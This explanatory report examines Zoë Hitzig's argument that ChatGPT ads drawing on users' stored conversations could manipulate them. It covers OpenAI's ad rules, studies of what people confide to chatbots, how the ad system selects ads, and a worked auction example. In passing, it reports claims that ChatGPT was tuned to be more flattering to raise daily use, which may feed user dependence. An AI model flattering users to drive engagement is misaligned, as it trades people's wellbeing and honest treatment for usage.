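# Zoë Hitzig's case that ChatGPT advertising built on intimate conversations enables manipulation

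## What Hitzig argued and what OpenAI had launched

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 and ran it without advertising for the first three years. On 16 January 2026 it announced plans for ads, and on 9 February it began testing them on users in the United States. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI as a researcher, resigned that day. She explained her reasons on 11 February in a guest essay in The New York Times, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*. She argued that advertising based on people's private conversations with ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand or prevent, and that selling it would give OpenAI strong reasons to break its own rules.

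Hitzig finished a doctorate in economics at Harvard in 2023, specialising in privacy, transparency and algorithms in markets, according to her profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which researches the internet. She has also published two books of poems, *Mezzanine* and *Not Us Now*, and was a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows during her time at OpenAI. By her own account, her job at the company was to help shape how it built and priced its models and to guide early safety policies. She had studied how people use ChatGPT before she wrote about what they confide to it. Her papers include *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), according to her page at the Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy, which has appointed her an assistant professor.

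On 11 March 2026, Anthropic launched a research body, the Anthropic Institute, and named Hitzig among its founding hires (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic is a rival of OpenAI and had promised to keep its own chatbot, Claude, free of ads, so a reader may fairly suspect that her essay did a competitor a favour. But in an interview recorded weeks before she left OpenAI, The Intelligence Horizon's *Zoë Hitzig Left OpenAI. Here’s What She Told Us Weeks Before*, she was already discussing how the incentives of AI companies and their users can diverge. The essay also contains almost no inside information. It relies on OpenAI's published principles, press reports and Facebook's public history, all of which anyone can check.

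### The advertising test

The launch was a change of course for OpenAI. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) cited that remark alongside internal projections of a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked the decision to a possible stock market listing. Two days before the announcement, OpenAI's competitor Google had insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, as Goldman (2026) noted in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. In early February another competitor, Anthropic, released four commercials mocking the idea of ads in chatbot conversations, two of them for the Super Bowl. Altman called them "clearly dishonest", according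 to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026).

The test covered logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. Subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans saw no ads. Free users could opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The company excluded accounts if the user said they were under 18 or it predicted that they were, and it barred ads from appearing near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Labeled ads appeared below ChatGPT's answers. In an example from Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026), someone who asked for recipe ideas might see an ad for a grocery delivery service.

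OpenAI had set out five principles for all this in January, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), a post by Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of its products. In plain words they were:

- Mission alignment: advertising is there to support OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities) benefits everyone, and to make AI more accessible.
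- Answer independence: ads do not influence what ChatGPT says, and OpenAI labels them and keeps them apart from the answer.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation and clear the data behind their ads, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them.
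- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT, and it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI's privacy promise keeps conversations from advertisers but lets OpenAI itself use them to choose ads. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* described a firewall between people's conversations and the ads they see, which OpenAI had not promised. OpenAI's promise about time spent is broader than Hitzig's version of it. She wrote that company principles forbid optimising engagement solely to earn more from ads, whereas the January text rules out optimising for time spent for any reason. It does not mention the number of people who open ChatGPT each day, which OpenAI was already trying to raise, according to press reports she cites.

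### Contextual and personalised advertising

OpenAI can choose ads by two methods, which use different amounts of information about the user. Contextual advertising uses the current conversation and at most some basic background, such as rough location or language. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* gives the example of a user on the free plan who asks for help choosing a mattress and sees an ad next to the answer because of that question. Personalised advertising also uses information about the user from beyond the current conversation, which can include past chats, ads the user has clicked or hidden, and memories (details that ChatGPT stores from one chat to the next).

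Suppose the mattress shopper had told ChatGPT a month earlier about lying awake since a separation. A contextual system would have no access to that conversation. A personalised system could, in principle, use it to favour a mattress whose advertiser promises an end to sleepless nights. In this report, the conversation archive means the stored record of what a user has told a chatbot, made up of past chats and saved memories. Hitzig calls it an "archive of human candor".

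In January OpenAI wrote that it would first test ads "based on your current conversation", which is contextual advertising, although the same post promised a switch for turning personalisation off. When the test began in February, OpenAI said it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. The ads were therefore personalised from the first day, and the setting was on by default, as Edwards (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*. Users could turn it off, or could separately stop OpenAI from using past chats and memory. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, people who turn personalisation off still see ads, chosen from the current chat.

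Read strictly, Hitzig's warning about advertising "built on that archive" applies to personalised ads. Contextual ads avoid most of the problem but not all, since a single long conversation can contain many intimate details. The rule about sensitive topics offers less protection than it may seem to, because it governs where an ad may appear. Neither the January nor the February post ruled out using past conversations about, say, depression to personalise an ad in a later chat about holidays.

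### The argument in five steps

Hitzig's essay is short and moves fast. Taken apart, it makes five claims, and they call for quite different kinds of evidence.

1. **People confided in ChatGPT partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda.** She mentions medical fears, relationship problems, and beliefs about God and the afterlife. Records of use can show how often people raise such things. Their reasons are harder to get at, because people may also confide in a chatbot that is simply free, patient and awake at three in the morning. An experiment could tell some users that ads will draw on their chats and compare what they disclose with what other users do. If they disclosed just as much, the belief would seem to have mattered little. Gizmodo cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which 83% of respondents would keep using the free plan despite ads, but that measures whether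 people would stay, and they might stay and say less.

2. **Advertising built on this record creates a potential for manipulation.** Manipulation here means influence that works by getting round a person's judgment, typically by being hidden or by exploiting a weakness, as opposed to giving reasons. A high click rate would prove little, then, since an ad can also succeed by being useful. Better evidence would come from a trial in which one group sees ads chosen from their archives and another sees ads chosen from the current chat. If the first group bought more things that they later regretted, or if the effect faded once people learned why they had seen the ad, that would support her. If the two groups behaved alike, it would count against her. She also holds that the tools for understanding the problem do not exist, and here outsiders have made a start: Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026),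 in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examined on a large scale who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Knowing who sees an ad is still some way from knowing what it does to their judgment.

3. **The first ads will probably follow OpenAI's rules.** Researchers can test this concession from outside by checking labels and placement, and by comparing ChatGPT's answers with and without ads in play. The result bears on the rest of the argument in an odd way. Good behaviour in the first months is what Hitzig predicted, so it cannot refute her. An early breach would prove her wrong on this point and make her larger fear more credible.

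4. **Revenue will press the company to override those rules, as she says it did at Facebook.** What would help most is a dated record of changes to OpenAI's rules, set beside the growth of its advertising income, with internal documents that show why the company made each change. Rules that held or tightened while the income grew would weaken her case. A loosened rule would not settle the matter by itself, because competition for users can lead to the same decision. Her own example runs into this difficulty. She suggests that the erosion "may already be under way", since OpenAI reportedly optimises for daily users, likely by making its model more flattering. But the ad test was two days old when the essay appeared. Any such optimisation came before ads had earned much of anything, so the pressure behind it came from somewhere else, or at most from the expectation of advertising.

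5. **Shutting out people who cannot pay and exploiting those who use the free version are not the only choices.** Hitzig takes the first danger seriously: she notes that the top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month. Her alternatives are subsidies from business customers, binding independent oversight of how OpenAI uses personal data, and trusts or cooperatives that control the data on users' behalf. Whether they are feasible is partly a matter of arithmetic (could a surcharge on businesses pay for free use by most of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users?) and partly one of institutional history, that is, whether similar bodies elsewhere have stood up to the companies they oversee. OpenAI's own free plan without ads is already a sort of middle way, although users pay for it with a lower message limit.

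Hitzig's warning assumes both that ads chosen using people's past conversations can manipulate them and that pressure for revenue will lead OpenAI to weaken its rules. If such ads affect people no differently from magazine ads, OpenAI could drop several of its rules and do less harm than she fears. But the rules already allow OpenAI to choose ads this way, so following them would not by itself remove the danger she describes. Her remedies depend less on her forecast about OpenAI, since someone who doubts it might still prefer binding rules to voluntary ones.

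### What she did not claim, and what OpenAI answered

Hitzig wrote "I don't believe ads are immoral or unethical", and added that they can be a critical source of revenue for a technology that is expensive to run. She warned of a "potential" for manipulation through ads, but did not accuse OpenAI of already doing this, and she expected the first version of the ads to be well behaved. She also raised harms that some users may already have suffered, including what psychiatrists have called "chatbot psychosis", but she connected these with flattery and dependence, not with ads. The risk she describes comes from OpenAI's own use of its archive of chats. She did not claim that advertisers read the chats, and the risk would exist even if they never did.

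OpenAI seems not to have publicly replied to Hitzig directly. CNN (2026) asked for comment and received no immediate response, and neither did Scripps News, whose report ran as ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*. Altman had defended the advertising plan that month, but in response to Anthropic's commercials. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them" and presented advertising as a way to offer AI to people who cannot afford a subscription. Hitzig grants that benefit in her essay, so his defence does not address most of her argument.

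Simo came closer to addressing Hitzig's concerns in an interview that Heath (2026) published as *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*. It came out on the same day as Hitzig's essay, but Heath had recorded it the previous Friday, so Simo was not responding to the essay. Simo, who had earlier helped build Facebook's advertising business, told him that ads would remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue for "probably forever". If that holds, the pressure Hitzig predicts should be weaker than it was at Facebook, which depended on advertising. Simo also said that the model has no information about whether an ad is present unless the user asks about it, and that the ad system would be more like Google's, which responds to what a person is trying to find, than like Facebook's. The comparison with Google fits ads chosen from the current conversation better than it fits the test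 that OpenAI began three days after the recording, in which past chats helped to choose the ad unless the user had turned that off.

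## What people tell chatbots, and why

Past chats are useful for choosing ads only if they contain something worth knowing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) is one of the best measurements of what people write to ChatGPT. Hitzig and six co-authors released the working paper five months before she resigned. Its results at first seem to weaken her case, because people used ChatGPT far more for schoolwork, writing and looking things up than for confiding in it.

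### How much intimate material there is

Chatterji and colleagues drew a random sample of messages sent on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025. According to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, the analysis covered 1.5 million conversations and the researchers did not read users' messages. Instead, a language model, GPT-5, sorted each message into one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages from the conversation as context. The team checked the model's labels against human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. David Deming, a co-author, still called the sorting "an art rather than a science" on his blog, forklightning.

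Only 1.9% of messages fell under "relationships and personal reflection". Deming cited this figure to dispute a Harvard Business Review article that had named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, based on posts on forums such as Reddit and Quora. Practical guidance was the largest category, at 28.3%, but more than a third of it was tutoring and teaching (10.2% of all messages). It also included a sub-topic covering health, fitness, beauty and self-care, which was smaller than tutoring and so made up less than 10.2% of messages. Questions about shampoo and questions about a lump would both count under that sub-topic. The researchers also sorted messages by purpose and classed 11% as "expressing", which includes play and exploration as well as personal reflection.

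In July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 2.6 billion a day. The 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection came to roughly 49 million messages a day, an average of about one per user every two weeks. For Hitzig's argument, the daily total matters less than the information that has accumulated about each person, and a single message can be enough to reveal an affair.

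The estimate could be too high or too low. The category includes some messages that are hardly intimate, such as a request for good first-date questions, and leaves out many intimate ones. A request to polish a letter to an estranged father, for example, may well count as writing. The category is also so small that if the model misplaced just one message in a hundred, the true share could be anywhere from 0.9% to 2.9%.

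OpenAI has kept publishing such figures, and its *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, still credits Hitzig as an author. Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, mainly because writing has fallen from 34% in July 2024 to 21%, as Rijo reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). The share of work messages on consumer accounts also fell steadily through the end of 2025. Axios pointed out in *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) that this shift could help OpenAI's advertising business.

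Outside researchers have found more sensitive use than the 1.9% suggests. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of Americans shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, and a language model classified 3.4 million of them by main subject. Health was the largest of 28 subjects, at 10.2%, and its share peaked around five and six in the morning. When the researchers counted every conversation about health, including emotional support, the share rose to 22%. Emotional support made up a fifth of those, or about 4% of all conversations. Roughly another 4% concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Panel members volunteered to share their chats, so the people with the most to hide are probably missing.

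In November 2026 The New York Times reported a higher estimate from an internal OpenAI document that an employee had passed on. The document put requests for life advice at about 15% of conversations, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems (Faisal, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, 2026). That would be about 7% of all conversations, more than three times the share in the 2025 paper. The gap may come partly from counting conversations instead of messages and partly from definitions, since the earlier paper could have counted a question about how to answer an ex as how-to advice or as writing. OpenAI has not published the document, so outsiders cannot check how it defined life advice.

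Health conversations alone are common enough to matter, whatever their exact share. OpenAI has reported that 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare questions and that 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week deal with health insurance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that Americans who turn to chatbots for health do so partly to diagnose themselves and to understand lab results, which are hard to get help with without revealing them.

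### Why people disclose it

Hitzig argues that people were candid with ChatGPT partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. Experiments that compare a computer with a person support a related but different reason, which is that people open up more when they think no human is listening. In a study published in 2014 by the psychologist Gale Lucas and colleagues, people went through a health interview with an animated character on a screen. The researchers told some of them that the character was automated and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. The experiment did not vary whether the interviewer had something to sell, so it cannot show whether people hold back when they suspect a commercial motive.

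ChatGPT users may be wrong to assume that no human reads their chats. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked internal documents, that people read users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can include sensitive personal information.

Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*. The participants, 14 women and four non-binary people aged 22 to 45, had all asked a general-purpose chatbot about sexual and reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion. The video interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered what people had asked, where they thought their data went and what worried them. The researchers chose participants who varied in age, location, chatbot and level of privacy concern, so the counts describe this group and not American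 women in general.

Eleven of the 18 participants had given a chatbot personal details, including menstrual cycle dates, symptoms of perimenopause, hormone test results and, in one case, bleeding during an abortion at home. The other seven had asked only general questions. Everyone liked the convenience, and ten valued the chatbot's compassionate, non-judgmental and private manner. Participants also described being drawn into saying more because the exchange felt intimate, giving more detail led to better-tailored answers, and the chatbot asked follow-up questions. One woman said ChatGPT was the only source she used that had asked her for details unprompted.

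Something like Hitzig's explanation did come up. Five participants found chatbots more objective than sources such as social media, doctors and friends, and one of the five said chatbots seemed less likely to manipulate. That participant mostly used Meta AI, which belongs to the owner of Facebook. Another spoke of trusting "the Google ChatGPT", apparently thinking Google had made it. Seven of the 18 participants mainly used a chatbot from Meta, Google or Microsoft, so if they believed it had no agenda, they did so even though its owner sells advertising.

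Twelve participants worried that companies would sell their data, leading to intrusive ads about their health. One imagined mentioning genital pain and then seeing an ad for an STD test, which she thought could be offensive. Another called ads tied to her conversations "weird" and "creepy". They mostly pictured companies selling data to outsiders, such as social media platforms and data brokers. OpenAI promises not to sell data, but an ad it chose from the same chat would look the same to the user. OpenAI's rule on sensitive topics should at least keep such an ad out of the health chat itself.

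These worries affected what people said, but unevenly. Fifteen participants had deliberately withheld something, including one who decided against asking about miscarriage. Yet fifteen were comfortable or neutral about using chatbots for sexual and reproductive health, and only three had changed their privacy settings. Abortion was the main exception, because people feared prosecution. Suspicion can therefore reduce disclosure when the stakes are high enough, but the interviews don't establish whether the prospect of an ad would have that effect. They also left out people who avoid chatbots altogether, among whom distrust would be clearest.

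Many people may never consciously decide to confide in a chatbot. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people ask chatbots subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job or whether a relationship is right for them. In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, this use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger people. The researchers also analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 participants donated from their own histories. Participants were often unaware of how they had been using chatbots this way, and said they were dissatisfied when they saw the results.

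Hitzig's explanation is therefore plausible for some people but probably not the main one. There is more evidence for convenience, better answers and having no one there to disapprove. Her warning about manipulation does not depend on that explanation, since a detail is just as useful for choosing an ad whatever led the person to reveal it. The explanation matters more for whether OpenAI is treating its users fairly. People who confided in ChatGPT before 2026 could not have taken its advertising business into account, because it did not yet exist.

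### From single chats to an archive

ChatGPT keeps a chat in the user's history until the user deletes it. Saved memories, such as a child's name or a food allergy, can outlast the chat they came from. ChatGPT can also draw directly on past chats when it answers a new question, so a passing remark in March can shape an answer in October and, if ad personalisation is on, possibly an ad.

Kaleva and colleagues interviewed 18 people, 15 of whom believed that companies keep copies of data that users delete. This was true of ChatGPT for several months in 2025, because a US court had ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. One participant shared an account with a partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information.

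The 52 people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues had written an average of about 2,700 prompts each. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a dedicated space in ChatGPT for users' medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). Deming mentioned on forklightning that many people use ChatGPT in one never-ending conversation that jumps between topics. For them, the difference between contextual and personalised advertising could be slight, because the "current conversation" may go back months.

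An archive can also reveal something that no single message does. Suppose that a man of 61 sends ChatGPT five requests over a year:

1. In January he wants recipes with stronger flavours, because garlic and coffee have stopped smelling of much.
2. In March he asks for high-fibre breakfasts to help with constipation.
3. In June he asks which bed rail to buy, since he has started thrashing about in his dreams.
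4. In September he wants exercises to make his handwriting bigger, after his niece could not read her birthday card.
5. In November he asks why his left arm hangs still when he walks, which he noticed in a wedding video.

A classifier that read the man's five messages one at a time might file them under recipes, health, products and how-to advice, but a neurologist who saw them all would think of Parkinson's disease. It can dull the sense of smell, cause constipation, make people act out their dreams, shrink their handwriting and stop one arm from swinging. The man has never named the disease and may not suspect he has it.

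The inference could also be wrong, since each of these signs has more common causes. Six participants in the interview study were uneasy about such mistakes. One described how a person might ask about abortion out of curiosity, later have a miscarriage, and find that the earlier question made the miscarriage look like an abortion. An advertising system could act on such a guess without showing it to the user, who would have no chance to correct it.

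### Does the archive have "no precedent"?

In the essay that DT Next reprinted, Hitzig wrote that the archive of ChatGPT conversations "has no precedent". One objection is that search engines and social networks have held equally sensitive data for years. In 2006 the internet company AOL released three months of searches by about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Within days, New York Times reporters had traced one set of searches to a widow in Georgia. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed that Facebook likes could predict sexual orientation fairly accurately, even though few of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay.

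Both cases show how much a company can learn without anyone confiding in it. But queries and likes leave more to guesswork than a conversation does. Take a woman who has been drinking more since her mother died:

| Record | Example | What it states outright | What remains to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search query | "how much wine is too much" | That someone wants to know | Who is drinking, how much and why |
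| Click or like | She follows a page about giving up alcohol | That the page interests her | Nearly everything, usually by comparing her with other users |
| Multi-turn conversation | She writes that she has drunk a bottle most nights since the funeral, that her husband does not know, and that she wants to stop before her daughter's wedding | The amount, the cause, the secret and the deadline | Whether it is true, and what she has left out |

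A long search history narrows the gap between what search engines and chatbots learn about a person, because a year of queries can show how much and how often someone does something, though it is less likely to show why. In the interview study, 11 of the 18 participants thought chatbots were riskier than the other sources they had used for health information. One participant said, "I don't have a lot of personal conversations with my general search engine".

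Email is a closer precedent than search. In 2004 Google began scanning the text of Gmail messages to choose ads, and in 2017 it announced that it would stop. Those messages could be as candid as anything in ChatGPT, and they included the writers' reasons. But people wrote them to each other, and Gmail did not reply with questions that drew out more. A chatbot can also receive things that people would not put in an email to anyone. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) described a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, though one case cannot show how common this is.

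OpenAI was also not the first company to put ads in a chatbot. Microsoft already had ads in Copilot, and by 2024 it planned to base some of them on the whole session instead of the latest prompt, as Privacy International noted in *From chatbots to adbots* (2024). Hitzig's phrase "no precedent" is too strong if taken literally, because companies had held data this sensitive before and had used both private letters and chatbot conversations to choose ads. The phrase is easier to defend as a claim about scale and detail. Hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT, and many have explained their problems to it in full sentences and answered its questions about them.

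## How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement from a conversation

OpenAI described its ad system in October 2026, eight months after the first ads appeared. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarised that description, and OpenAI's help pages for users and advertisers provide much of the remaining detail. These sources show that a language model interprets the conversation to propose ads, which goes well beyond matching keywords.

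Suppose the mattress shopper from earlier asks ChatGPT to help her choose and adds that she gets hot at night and has $800 to spend. ChatGPT suggests three types, and she replies, "What about the second one, in a queen?"

### From the chat to a single ad

The system first turns the conversation into two things it can search with, one of which is a set of search queries. The shopper's last message does not contain the word "mattress", so a useful query has to draw on earlier messages and might read "cooling queen mattress under $800". According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), OpenAI built a custom language model to infer what a user wants over several turns.

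The other is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A model assigns the numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the chat becomes (0.9, 0.1), an ad for cooling mattresses becomes (0.8, 0.2), and an ad for tax software becomes (0.1, 0.9). Plotted as points, the mattress ad is about 0.14 from the chat and the tax ad is about 1.13 away. Texts can be close without sharing any words, so a chat about waking up sweaty could be close to an ad for "breathable bedding".

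The system then looks for ads near the chat. Comparing the chat with every ad would be slow, so the system uses approximate-neighbour indexes, which organise the ads in advance so that a search checks only the most likely matches. The search sometimes misses the closest match, but it is fast enough to run while someone waits for an answer.

Next, a language model that OpenAI has trained further for this job interprets the chat and suggests candidate ads. EconoTimes distinguishes this step from the search, which only finds possibilities. The model can account for the person's situation. If the shopper mentioned that her new mattress had arrived that morning, a similarity search might still return mattresses, but the model could suggest sheets.

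Candidate ads go through separate checks for eligibility, relevance and engagement. Other filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates. OpenAI then uses a separate tool, not the language model, to run an auction that chooses the winner and sets the price. A final check can still block an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late to display.

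The winning ad appears below the answer in a labelled unit with the advertiser's name, logo, headline, description and image. The unit also includes a neutral introduction to the ad, written by another model rather than the advertiser. A user sees one unit at a time, although Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Multi-Advertiser Placements & Ads Manager Updates* (2026) reported a small test that put several advertisers in the same unit. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual ad that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image, rather than below the answer, and disappears when the image is finished.

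### How the answer stays separate

The advertising system has its own services, models and code, separate from the system that writes the answer, so the reply still arrives on time if the advertising system is slow or fails. As Simo said, ChatGPT does not see the ad unless the user asks about it, which the user does by selecting "Ask ChatGPT" on the ad. ChatGPT may then refer to that discussion in later chats if the user lets it draw on past ones.

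Keeping the ad system separate is meant to stop ads from influencing answers, but the ad system still needs the conversation to choose ads. For users with personalisation on, it can also use answers that ChatGPT has tailored to them. Suppose ChatGPT remembers the shopper's separation and writes, "Since you have been sleeping badly since the spring, I would avoid anything too firm." Something the shopper confided earlier is now in the current chat, where it can help determine which ad appears.

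The evidence that ChatGPT's ad selection is separate from its answers is OpenAI's own account. Outsiders cannot inspect the code, though they can compare answers with and without ads. Even if the code is separate, OpenAI could still train the answering model with revenue in mind, which could let advertising influence the answers.

### What the system knows about the user

OpenAI's help page for users, as it stood in late October 2026, lists what the ad system can draw on with personalisation off and on:

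| Information | Personalisation off | Personalisation on |
|---|---|---|
| Current chat | Used | Used, including answers tailored to the user |
| General location and language | Used | Used |
| Past chats and saved memories | Not used | Used, unless the user turns them off separately |
| Ads the user has clicked, hidden or otherwise reacted to | Not used | Used |
| Topics recorded to make ads more relevant | Not used | Used |

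Contextual advertising may be less clearly separate from personalised advertising than the table suggests. ChatGPT can use memories in its answers even when a user has turned ad personalisation off. OpenAI lists tailored answers as a signal only for personalised ads, which implies that the system ignores them when personalisation is off. To do that, it would have to filter out the sentence about sleeping badly while keeping the rest of the chat, and OpenAI does not explain how on that page.

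Users can also view their past ads and the topics behind them, ask why a particular ad appeared, and hide or report it. They can delete their advertising data, which OpenAI removes from its servers within 30 days. This does not delete their chats, so the system could presumably pick similar topics again if personalisation stayed on. Temporary Chats show no ads. Users on the Free plan can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

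### What advertisers provide

Advertisers supply the ad, a landing page (the web page that opens after a click) and "context hints", which describe conversations, topics or keywords for which the product may be relevant. A mattress company could write "people furnishing a first flat" or "trouble staying cool at night". OpenAI tells advertisers that hints guide the matching but do not work as exact keywords or guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation. Some advertisers can also list negative phrases to keep their ads away from certain subjects.

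An advertiser also chooses whether to pay for views, pay for clicks, or have OpenAI look for people likely to take an action such as buying something, which the industry calls a conversion. It can set a maximum bid by hand, and OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5 for a click. OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* describes an alternative setting, the default for eligible new groups of ads, that automatically adjusts bids to get as many clicks or conversions as possible from the budget.

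OpenAI therefore controls much of the decision. It interprets the chat, writes the queries, judges how well each ad fits and often sets the bid. An advertiser may not know that a remark about a separation helped to place its ad, and may not have intended it. If manipulation did occur, it could come from a system that had learned which ads get clicks in which conversations, without anyone planning it.

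### A worked auction

In early November 2026 OpenAI told advertisers that it used a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". "Relevance-weighted" means the system considers how well each ad fits as well as the bid, so the highest bid does not automatically win. "Second-price" means the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up, which may be much less than its own bid.

In the simplest version, each ad gets a score:

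score = bid × relevance

The highest score wins, and the winner pays this much for a click:

price = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose two companies want to reach the mattress shopper. Company A promises an end to sleepless nights and bids $4 a click. Company B sells cooling mattresses and bids $3. Using only the current chat, the system gives A a relevance of 0.5 and B a relevance of 0.8, because she asked about staying cool. A scores 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and B scores 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. B wins despite its lower bid and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 a click.

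Now suppose she has personalisation on, and the system finds the chat from a month ago in which she described lying awake since her separation. A's relevance rises to 0.7 and its score to 2.8. B's score is still 2.4, so A wins and pays $3.43 (2.4 ÷ 0.7).

The price of a click has risen by 37%, but OpenAI's income also depends on how many people click. If relevance reflects the chance of a click, and a score of 0.8 means eight clicks per thousand showings, B's ad would earn OpenAI 8 × $2.50 = $20 per thousand showings and A's would earn 7 × $3.43 = $24. In this example, the archive raises revenue by a fifth, although neither company has changed its bid.

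More information can also reduce the platform's revenue. If the old chats had shown that A's mattress was a poor match, its relevance might have fallen to 0.3 and its score to 1.2. B would then have won at $1.50 a click, bringing in only $12 per thousand showings. Knowing more about a person can leave one ad far ahead of the rest, and in a second-price auction the winner pays little when the runner-up is weak. This should happen less as more advertisers join and strong runners-up become easier to find. OpenAI has been opening the auction to more advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers can now bid through two outside companies' software. Better matches may also produce more sales, which would give advertisers a reason to bid more in future.

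The important number for Hitzig's argument is A's relevance, which rose from 0.5 to 0.7. It could have risen because the mattress suits a restless sleeper or because someone who is exhausted and newly alone is easier to persuade, and the auction works the same way in both cases.

The figures in this example are invented, and OpenAI's exact formula may differ. OpenAI has not published how it measures relevance, and it says it also considers expected "outcomes", which could include purchases. By 17 November it had removed the sentence about the second-price auction from its page for advertisers, with no explanation there. It may have changed the auction or only the page. If winners now paid their full bids, OpenAI would still earn more from showing A's advertisement than B's ($28 per thousand showings against $24), at least until the companies adjusted their bids.

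### Customer lists

Advertisers can also use customer-list targeting, in which they upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers and OpenAI matches them to ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, an advertiser can show a campaign only to people on the list, exclude them from it, or multiply its bid for them by a factor of 0.1 to 10.

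A multiplier can change the result of an auction even when past chats aren't used. Suppose the shopper once gave company A her email address, and A now doubles its bid for everyone on its list, which raises its bid for her to $8. With the original relevance of 0.5, A scores 4.0, beats B's 2.4 and pays 2.4 ÷ 0.5 = $4.80 a click.

Joseph Cox of the technology news site 404 Media tried the advertising system in October 2026. His two ads read "ChatGPT isn't private. OpenAI hires humans to read users' chats", and linked to his earlier report on this. He entered a context hint aimed at people asking about privacy or current technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). Cox writes in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (2026) that he did not upload anyone's details. His test shows that an outsider can place an ad using hints. His reporting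 on uploaded lists is based on the options OpenAI offers advertisers, which OpenAI's own instructions confirm.

Cox called this kind of targeting "pretty normal in the advertising world" but doubted that most ChatGPT users realise an ad may have reached them because someone uploaded their phone number. OpenAI replied that being on a list does not by itself cause an ad to appear, and that advertisers cannot see who matched or pick out individuals. It also said a list needs at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can use it to include people or adjust bids.

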